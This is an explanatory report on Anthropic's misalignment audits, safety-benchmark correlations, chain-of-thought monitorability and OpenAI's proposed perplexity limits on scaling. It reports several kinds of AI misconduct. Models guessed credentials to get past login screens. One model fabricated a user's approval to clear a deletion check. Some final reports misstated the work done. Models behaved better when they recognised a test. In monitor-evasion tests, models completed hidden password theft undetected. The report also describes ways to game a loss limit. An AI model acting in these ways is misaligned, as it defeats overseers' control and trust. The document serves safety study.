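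The judge scores almost every transcript on every dimension, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for sexual content. This makes the averages depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, so Anthropic considers them useful mainly for comparing models in the same audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, by hugobowne, reports that Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour. Later models with scores near 3 are not necessarily worse, because Anthropic has since added scenarios, including some that tempt a model to break out of its test environment.

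### Four Claude models in order of size

In his post of 4 December 2026, Kaplan compared four recent models. IT之家 gives their misalignment audit scores, from the smallest pretrained model to the largest:

| Model | Misalignment audit score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Fable's score is 16% lower than Haiku's, or 24% lower if the scale starts at 1 and only points above 1 are counted. If the four models were equally aligned and only noise separated their scores, this order would occur one time in 24.

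The series is evidence against the view that misbehaviour inevitably grows with size. It fits the idea that similar post-training works better on a larger model, as Bai and colleagues found for preference training on TruthfulQA. But these four models were not a controlled experiment. Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, so Anthropic had seven more weeks to improve its methods for Fable. It may also have put more alignment work into its most capable model.

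Size was a weaker predictor of the order in earlier generations. Mythos is a more capable class than Opus, yet Anthropic reported that Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on its audit. Mythos 5.1 improved on Mythos 5 but was still slightly worse than Opus 5. In 2025, the small Haiku 4.5 compared well with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 on many measures, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*. The newer model did better in every comparison except the one between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, which suggests that improvements in training matter at least as much as size.

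Capability rose quickly over the same period. Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index using internal as well as public benchmarks, so its scores differ from those in the public index. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos Preview, released two months later, about 161. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. Along with this gain in capability, Mythos Preview improved on almost every safety measure in the audit, often by a lot.

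The alignment and capability scores have no common unit, so plotting them on one graph would not show which improves faster. thezvi writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that five points on Anthropic's index roughly double a model's chance of success at a given task. The audit has no such conversion, so a fall of 0.12 could mean slightly milder behaviour in most sessions or much better behaviour in a few.

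The public capability data also cover later models than the alignment series, which stops at Fable 5.2. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the last is well above Fable 5.2 in capability.

### What an average leaves out

An average over thousands of sessions is almost useless for detecting rare, severe acts. If one session in 1,000 went from the best possible score to the worst, the average would rise by only 0.009, a tenth of the gap between Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. A behaviour that occurs in one in 100,000 sessions has a 4% chance of appearing in 4,100 sessions. In 100 million sessions of ordinary use, it would occur about 1,000 times.

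Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to the company's internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the assessment. Its review mentioned thin coverage of rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of sessions could measure behaviours that rare, and called this an inherent limit of such tests. Anthropic also listed gaps that more work could narrow, such as very long tasks, groups of agents, languages other than English, and tasks that can only be completed by breaking out of the test environment.

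A model with a good average score can also fail nearly every time in one situation. Anthropic gave models computer tasks that began at a login screen, without supplying a password. Every production Claude model it tested tried to guess or find credentials in 100% of attempts, and Mythos 5.1 took more drastic measures in around 20%. This was partly because some reinforcement learning tasks had also left out the password, so the model earned rewards in training for getting past the login screen.

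Anthropic checked all of its computer-use tasks and found that around half either encouraged cheating or made it easy. It removed these tasks from future runs. Its earlier checks had missed the loopholes partly because the models it used to test the tasks weren't capable enough to find them. This is a case of alignment work falling behind capability. But Anthropic then found that weaker models could discover more of the loopholes when given much more compute and better instructions, so a laboratory may be able to close some of this gap by spending more.

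The developer also runs the audit and supplies the judge. Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour slightly more leniently, by 0.1 points out of 10, when told that the transcript came from Claude. This bias is about as large as the gap between Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, but it would not change the order of four Claude models unless the judge favoured some of them over others. It would be a bigger problem in a comparison with another company's models.

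Outside checks of these system cards have sometimes covered only the documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, examines the card's transparency and verifiability but does not test the models. Outsiders could learn more by rerunning the audit with their own scenarios and a judge model from another developer.

### Safety benchmarks that mostly measure capability

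Larger models might score better on an alignment test simply because they are better at tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to check any benchmark for this. Their term "safetywashing" means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores in a table B with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most, PC₁. A model's capability score is its position along that combination:

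$$\text{capability}_i=(B\cdot PC_1)_i.$$

This single number captured 71% of the variation among the chat models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. For n models it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

if no models tie, where dᵢ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100% and opposite rankings give −100%.

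| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long passages, used in oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in oversight research | 77.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between answers | 62.1% |
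| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding biased guesses | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so TruthfulQA and ETHICS tracked general capability more closely than one capability benchmark typically tracked another. Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena ratings as their measure of general ability. Most of the strong correlations with training compute were similar in size.

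In the ethics tests, more capable models scored higher on knowing what is right but not on behaving well. Ren and colleagues suggest this distinction tentatively and say that each benchmark still has to be checked. They also found that the choice of formula can matter as much as the subject. Two common measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, gave very different results. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, and the other measure had a 20.1% correlation. The Brier score also rewards a model for getting more answers right, so it is misleading across models of different ability, though it can still fairly compare two calibration methods on the same model.

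A benchmark can correlate with capability and still measure something that matters. Someone who asks a medical question is better off with a model that doesn't repeat common falsehoods, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger pretraining run. Ren and colleagues mainly want to know whether safety research caused the improvement. If the question is instead whether alignment keeps up with capability, a high correlation is good news about the property the benchmark measures, since ordinary scaling is already improving it. Dedicated alignment work is then most needed where the correlation is low or negative.

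For Kaplan's four models, the formula gives a correlation of 100% between size and good behaviour, though swapping Opus and Fable would lower it to 80%. Larger models may score better partly because they are more competent. A more competent model is more likely to notice that a request is harmful or that it has misread a file, and Anthropic's audit counts both kinds of failure across its dimensions. Anthropic could apply the formula to each dimension separately to show where larger models behave better and where they only make fewer mistakes.

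The 2024 correlations may not hold for later models. The models tested included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far weaker than those of 2026. The strongly negative correlation for sycophancy agrees with the early experiments on model size, but Anthropic's audit found Mythos 5.1 less sycophantic overall than the company's previous models, even though it was more capable. By then, developers had spent years working on sycophancy.

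### When a model recognises the test

Kaplan himself warned that the fall in scores is harder to interpret because larger models are more aware of being evaluated, IT之家 reports. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would get a better score without being any safer to use.

The problem also affects smaller models. Anthropic decided not to report full results for Haiku 4.5 on tests that tempt a model into blackmail, murder or framing someone for a crime. Anthropic explains in the system card, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that the model's output often identified the scenario as a test, and that the model probably recognized tests even when its output didn't mention them.

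Anthropic measured the effect directly in Opus 4.6 by suppressing the internal activity that represents being evaluated and running the audit again. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, according to the card as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Results on other tests changed little. This is better evidence than counting how often a model mentions a test, because it shows what happens when the model's awareness of being evaluated is reduced.

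A simple calculation shows how much evaluation awareness would be needed to explain Kaplan's series. Suppose that a model scores a perfect 1 whenever it recognises a test, and that Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 otherwise behave equally badly. If Haiku recognises 20% of the tests, Fable would have to recognise 39% for awareness to account for the whole gap. If Fable recognised 26%, awareness would account for about a third of it. For comparison, evaluation awareness in the audit rose by about 30% from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, though hugobowne notes that this came more from the wording of refusals than from changed reasoning.

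Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity at a given word into a description in English. In some cases the description indicated that the model thought it was in a fake environment and was being tested on whether it would refuse, and it complied with the request anyway. It might have refused a real one. (A model that treats real situations as fake is dangerous for the same reason, and the audit now tests for that too.)

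In another case, the model handled a long conversation with an emotionally dependent user well, repeatedly encouraging them to see friends and a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool described it as "a reward-model scoring example". These findings came mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common silent awareness is. If Anthropic repeated the Opus 4.6 experiment on all four models in Kaplan's series, it could estimate how much of the trend would remain.

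### Reading a model's reasoning

If a test can't be trusted, a developer can watch what the model does in real use and read the reasoning it writes before acting (its chain of thought). This works only as long as the reasoning reveals enough about the model's behaviour, a property researchers call monitorability.

Guan and colleagues (2025) built a widely used set of tests for it, which *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes. A separate monitor reads the chain of thought, without seeing the final answer, and tries to work out something about the model's behaviour:

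- In intervention tests, the researchers change something in the prompt, check that this changes the model's behaviour, and see whether the monitor can detect the influence.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible routes to a solution, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
- In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts a feature of the final response, such as whether the model took a harmful action.

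For outcome tests, the score is the geometric mean of two rates: how often the monitor catches the behaviour when it is present, and how often it correctly finds nothing when it is absent. A monitor with rates of 90% and 40% scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60%, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero because its second rate is zero.

Guan and colleagues found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, according to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). One exception is DiffusionGemma, which produces text in blocks. It wrote less reasoning than the ordinary Gemma model in those tests but was about as easy to monitor.

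In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used simpler measures. They had a language model rate whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored high on difficult problems. Emmons and colleagues say these ratings measure monitorability under normal conditions and can't replace tests with a model that is trying to evade the monitor.

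Larger models may be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A large model may need no visible reasoning for a problem that a small model has to work through in writing. This suggests that a developer might make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that reasons at greater length, provided it does the task as well.

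If the smaller model has a quarter of the parameters but generates six times as many tokens, it needs 1.5 times the compute, which would be an alignment tax of 50% by Leike's measure. The smaller model also can't be used for tasks that only the largest model can do, which are often the ones a developer most wants to monitor.

Architecture and training could reduce monitorability further. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that models that reason in internal numbers instead of text would be harder to observe. It also asks whether models would write less revealing reasoning if they knew someone was monitoring it.

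Anthropic has tested whether its models can evade monitoring using LinuxArena, a set of tasks on real Linux machines. It instructs a model to complete ordinary work and a harmful side task, such as stealing a password, without alerting a monitor. Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in about 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13% with it, the highest rates for any model Anthropic had released. It also evaded the monitor more often when it wrote less, which fits the finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor.

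These rates measure what a model can do when told to deceive, with instructions chosen to make it as stealthy as possible. They don't show that Mythos 5.1 would try this without being told to, and most attempts failed. But they are a reason not to judge progress by the audit score alone, because a model can become both less inclined to misbehave and better at hiding it. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and a stronger one might have caught more. Kaplan still expects separate monitors to catch specific misconduct, such as tampering with an evaluation, if developers make them more capable as the monitored models grow.

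### Better scores and a higher risk rating

Anthropic's risk ratings for its models have risen as their audit scores have improved. It called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin, but also the one that probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" (quoted by hugobowne in *Section 4a*).

| Model | Alignment results | Anthropic's rating of alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
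| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Best-aligned model it had released | Very low, but higher than before |
| Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Better than Mythos 5, slightly worse than Opus 5 | Low |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | Lowest score of Kaplan's four | Low |

These two judgements are compatible. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, explains that people give a more capable model more important work and watch it less closely, so its mistakes can do more damage. *Claude Opus 4.8*, by the same writer, argues that alignment techniques are improving, but more slowly than capabilities. Barak holds much the same view.

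Anthropic attributed the change from "very low" to "low" in September to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The change did not come from the audit, so a few real events affected Anthropic's overall judgement more than thousands of simulated sessions did. This is reasonable because the audit measures rare acts poorly.

Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks helped cause some of the recent incidents, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). It has thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and checking them will take more work if training more capable models keeps requiring more of them.

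Anthropic found milder failures when it monitored its own use of Fable 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model worked around restrictions to finish what a user had asked for. In one case, a safety check required the user's approval before deleting something, and the model made up a quotation from the user granting it.

### Failure rate, severity and use

The expected harm from a model over some period is

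$$H = r \times s \times v,$$

where r is the share of tasks on which it fails, s is the average harm per failure, and v is the number of tasks. An audit gives some information about r, but none about v and little about s. In this invented example, the older model fails at 0.01%, the upper limit that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1's workarounds, and harm is the time people need to repair the damage:

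| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Tasks per month | 10 million | 40 million |
| Failures per month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Average repair time | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Total harm per month | 1,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

Although the newer model fails half as often, it causes ten times as much total harm. Its failure rate would have to fall to 1 in 200,000 to keep harm at the old level.

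Some measured failure rates have fallen quickly. Anthropic checked how often models' final reports clearly contradicted what they had done on a shared set of training tasks. The rate fell from 0.59% for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 0.18% for Mythos 5.1, released in September. With that drop, the total harm from such false reports would not rise unless severity multiplied by use grew more than 3.3 times over those seven months. But other recent models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%, so most of the improvement came early and the rate may have stopped falling.

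Average severity is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate, because one event can dominate it. The newer model in the example fails 24,000 times a year. Suppose one of those failures is a major breach that takes a million hours to repair. The breach would raise the average from 5 hours to about 47. In any month without a breach, the company's records would show an average of 5 hours, and the model would appear about one-ninth as harmful as it was.

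## Proposals to limit scaling until safety methods catch up

A laboratory can give its safety work time to catch up by delaying training of its next model, but it may lose its lead if competitors continue training theirs. Under most of the proposals from late 2026, all the leading developers would therefore accept the same limit.

### Why a laboratory acting alone underspends on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is c − s, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

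A team values its own safe victory at 1, another team's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins safely, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. That is worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore holds back only if s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses

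$$s^{*}=\min\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{e}\right).$$

With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of a disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance falls to 50%, and if enmity is 0.2 or below, the leader can take every precaution. Extra teams raise the chance of a disaster because the leader usually has a smaller lead. With complete enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

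Information about capability also raises the risk in this model. If neither of two such teams knows its own capability or the other's, the chance of a disaster is 50% instead of 67%. This is a problem for laboratories that publish measurements of their progress, because a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to cut precautions. But the teams in the model can't make binding agreements, and a common limit on scaling needs measurements that everyone can see.

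The model exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it assumes that safety work only puts a developer at a disadvantage. Competition encourages some alignment work, as it did with InstructGPT, but it is less likely to encourage precautions that customers never notice, such as delaying a training run.

### Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards

Before 2026, the main proposal was the if-then commitment. A company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. It promises that if tests show a model has this ability, it will not release or further develop the model until certain safeguards are in place. This promise is easier to make than a general pause because the company has to slow down only when a specific risk appears.

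Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares these commitments to the first version of a software product. They are often vague and come with little justification, and companies label them as preliminary. He thinks rigorous risk management could take decades to develop, so companies should try something, notice the problems and revise it. He also thinks critics should focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the open questions.

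A company can also revise its policy to remove the most demanding commitment. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It rewrote its policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in the race model similarly takes only the precautions that its lead allows. If two laboratories with this exception were equally advanced, neither would pause.

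Threshold policies also depend on someone having thought of the dangerous ability and written a test for it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects future models to have important abilities that developers may not be testing for yet. He wants a limit based on something more general.

### OpenAI's loss curve and the proposed common limits

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The company measures it on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, each log-perplexity can be converted into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token (strictly, the geometric mean):

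| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive written reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| Next window | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Small differences in loss compound over a text. A model whose loss is 0.30 lower per token than another's gives a 100-token passage a probability about ten trillion times as high.

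Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems once the company upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. He thinks a similar jump could happen in deep learning research, and that AI could help bring a wave of basic advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

The curve was nearly flat for almost three years, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and has fallen steeply since GPT-5.3. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

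The evidence that particular abilities depend on particular levels of loss is weaker. OpenAI matched the abilities to the levels afterwards, and Pachocki writes that nobody could have predicted the levels at which they would appear. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also points out that almost everything about the models was improving over the same period, so the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics.

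Pachocki proposes that developers agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and promise not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. He expects the usual alignment audits to become less reliable as loss falls, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested or trained. After the first limit, developers would agree on another limit and milestone.

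OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry limits on AI tied to perplexity but set neither a first limit nor a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds, citing Reuters, that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

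A developer could make such a milestone concrete by planting misbehaviour in a model's work and counting how often the monitor misses it. The monitor would have to catch about 300 cases in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. That result would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour tested, and only to models no better at hiding it than the one used in the test. Models held back by the limit would be more capable than that one, so developers would have to leave a margin or repeat the test in stages as they scaled past the limit.

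Mint's *Explained* reproduces four weaknesses of the metric that Pachocki himself lists. Laboratories use different data, the score doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

Because the floor is unknown, it is hard to say how far apart two limits are. If the floor is 0.50, lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 removes 27% of the reducible loss, the part above the floor. If the floor is 0.60, the same step removes 44%. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equally spaced limits could allow bigger and bigger jumps in capability.

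### The same text cut into different tokens

Developers also split text into tokens in different ways, which changes the loss per token even when two models predict the text equally well. Suppose that two models each have a total loss of 200 on the same passage. One company's tokeniser, the program that splits the text, produces 220 tokens and the other's produces 260:

$$\frac{200}{220}\approx 0.91,\qquad \frac{200}{260}\approx 0.77.$$

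With a limit of 0.80, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue. The two companies could well be OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, so an unadjusted comparison would put its models closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees, including Boaz Barak, replied that OpenAI's post wasn't a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokens per word would be easy.

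One remedy is to divide the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on the tokeniser:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{total loss}}{\ln 2\times\text{number of bytes}}.$$

If the passage has 900 bytes, both models score 0.32 bits per byte.

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested this measure when he published his company's result, a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base. That figure is a loss per token, but it can be compared directly with OpenAI's because Microsoft uses the same tokeniser and had permission to use OpenAI's test text. Suleyman placed MAI-2 Base close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He called the shared test text a special case and said other comparisons would need new evaluation data.

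A test on one company's code would not be fair to everyone, even if it were scored in bits per byte. OpenAI's models may have trained on other code by the same programmers, which would make the held-out code easier for them to predict. A neutral body could instead collect new text and keep it secret until the test.

A change of tokeniser can also distort a single company's curve. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* suggests that OpenAI's chart may not correct for the new tokeniser introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser produced 5% fewer tokens for the same text, GPT-4o's reported loss of 0.904 would be about 0.86 in the old units, and the flat part of the curve would understate progress.

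### More capability at the same loss

Kaplan replied on 4 December with the loss curve of the Claude models. 机器之心 reports that the unreleased November model at the end of the curve has a much lower loss than its predecessors. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units.

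Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he doesn't think it is enough as the basis for a limit. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's own models. IT之家 gives their loss and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
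| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

The table also partly supports Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the long reinforcement learning on reasoning that produced o1 and o3, yet GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. Better pretraining and more reinforcement learning both appear to raise capability, but a loss limit restricts only pretraining.

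It is less clear how far reinforcement learning could go on its own. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, each training run approached a performance ceiling, and a larger model did better with much less reinforcement learning compute. This suggests a limit on pretraining would eventually slow progress in reinforcement learning too, but perhaps not until models were already very capable.

Kaplan also worries that developers would respond to such a limit by working harder on reinforcement learning. Flawed tasks can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals, as Anthropic found when it checked its own computer-use tasks. But stronger pretraining can also make a model's written reasoning less revealing. IT之家 reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when told to. A loss limit might therefore help keep models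 monitorable, even if it shifted some risk into post-training.

Measuring training compute instead would not avoid this problem. A rule covering models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some that, according to its chief architect Sam McCandlish, advanced the frontier. Loss at least reflects efficiency improvements as well as compute. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on pretraining scale rest on a weakening assumption, because companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use to improve their models.

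### Kaplan's alternatives

Kaplan proposes that developers combine several measures. They would benchmark the finished model, for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and test directly whether a model can evade monitoring. They would also track how much AI speeds up their research, let outside auditors into their offices, and wait before using a new model internally to build its successor.

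Benchmarks of finished models would have put o3 above GPT-4.5. But a developer gets the score only after training the model, when thieves could already steal the weights and employees may want to start using the model. A developer can forecast loss before the run, so loss gives an earlier warning. Benchmarks also become too easy over time, so Pachocki expects loss to stay informative for longer.

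AI's contribution to research is harder to measure precisely. The evaluation organisation METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Tech Trenches reports that METR estimated capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If a rule required a laboratory to stop at twice the former pace, that range would be too wide to show whether Anthropic had reached the limit.

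### Gaming the limit and storing up progress

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project examine a simple version of Pachocki's idea in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. In this version, companies agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. They think this would be good, but not as good as some other ways to slow down.

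One concern is that a developer could make a model look less capable than it is. If a very capable model gave the letter Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text with a Z would be infinite, because −log 0 is infinite. An auditor would notice that immediately, but a developer could be more subtle. If the model gave one token in every 1,000 a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, its average loss would rise by about 0.1. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then appear to have a loss of 0.79, with almost no effect on its usefulness.

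An auditor could find this trick by looking at the loss on each token instead of the average. Larsen and colleagues also suggest a short round of extra training to bring out abilities the company has hidden. Other cases would be harder to judge. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to adopt a different training objective, such as predicting several tokens at once, and score worse on ordinary prediction as a side effect.

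Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, also thought developers could easily raise perplexity without losing the capabilities they care about. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be even easier to game. He agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would not be enough, and preferred to stop all training until developers had agreed on rules.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, the progress that builds up unused while a limit is in force. Suppose a limit of 0.70 lasts a year and researchers halve the compute needed for any given loss every six months. When the limit ends, the same computers can do the work of four times as many. With the exponent of 0.054 from the early scaling law, the loss would fall by about 7% in the next run, from 0.70 to 0.65. The developer would pass through the window that worries Pachocki in that one run. Someone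 could also steal or leak the unused methods, which would help a developer that had never accepted the limit.

Almost every way of slowing down creates some kind of overhang, which allows faster progress once the limit is lifted. If a rule moves compute away from capability research, a company can move it back later. If a rule delays the release of models, more capable ones accumulate inside the company. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. Developers might also lift the limit gradually or never lift it. Larsen and colleagues would favour the proposal much more if it also restricted research on more efficient pretraining.

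Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. A lasting slowdown would therefore have to limit more than perplexity. They still see value in starting with an imperfect standard, because companies could amend it, and they think a reasonable third party could build a shared test set and judge compliance.

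Advocates of an immediate slowdown don't consider the unknown floor or the missing link to practical tests very serious, because these problems mainly affect when to apply a limit. Their proposal would need a safety milestone only to end the slowdown, but Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

### Safety cases before training

In September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to prepare a safety case before a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. For a training run, the developer might argue that it can contain the model, that monitors will catch escape attempts, and that thieves can't take the weights. A reviewer then looks for weak steps in the argument.

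A safety case can cover risks that no single number captures, including risks from reinforcement learning, which a loss limit leaves out. It also lets a company with better safeguards train a more capable model. But there is no model to test before the training run, so the safety case has to rely on earlier models and a forecast of the new one. A loss curve would help here, even if used only for planning, because it would give the reviewer some idea of how large a jump the company expects.

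Pachocki's November proposal puts the review after training. He wants common standards for challenging safety cases by the time developers first use the new models. Reviewers would have better evidence by then, but the company would already have paid for the training run and the model would exist.

Larsen and colleagues think a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a perplexity limit, because people can disagree about whether an argument is viable. A company that reviews its own case can lower the standard when it falls behind a competitor, as the race model predicts it would.

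### Anthropic's delay and the proposed waiting periods

Amodei published his plan on 30 November. It combines a proposal for federal law with steps Anthropic had already taken, including delaying its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

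Besides moving staff, Anthropic is using the delay to train sensitive models on isolated computers and repair software vulnerabilities. It has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up some of the lost time. The delay therefore slows capability research by less than six weeks.

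Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that period, nobody at the company may use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

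The comparison makes sense if AI systems start to build their successors quickly. If each generation has to wait before it can help with the next, a 14-day rule allows at most 26 generations a year. A 60-day rule allows six, and a 90-day rule allows four. The wait has little effect while development is slow and a large one if it speeds up:

| Time to build the next model | Pace with a 14-day wait | Pace with a 60-day wait | Pace with a 90-day wait |
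|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 93% | 75% | 67% |
| 90 days | 87% | 60% | 50% |
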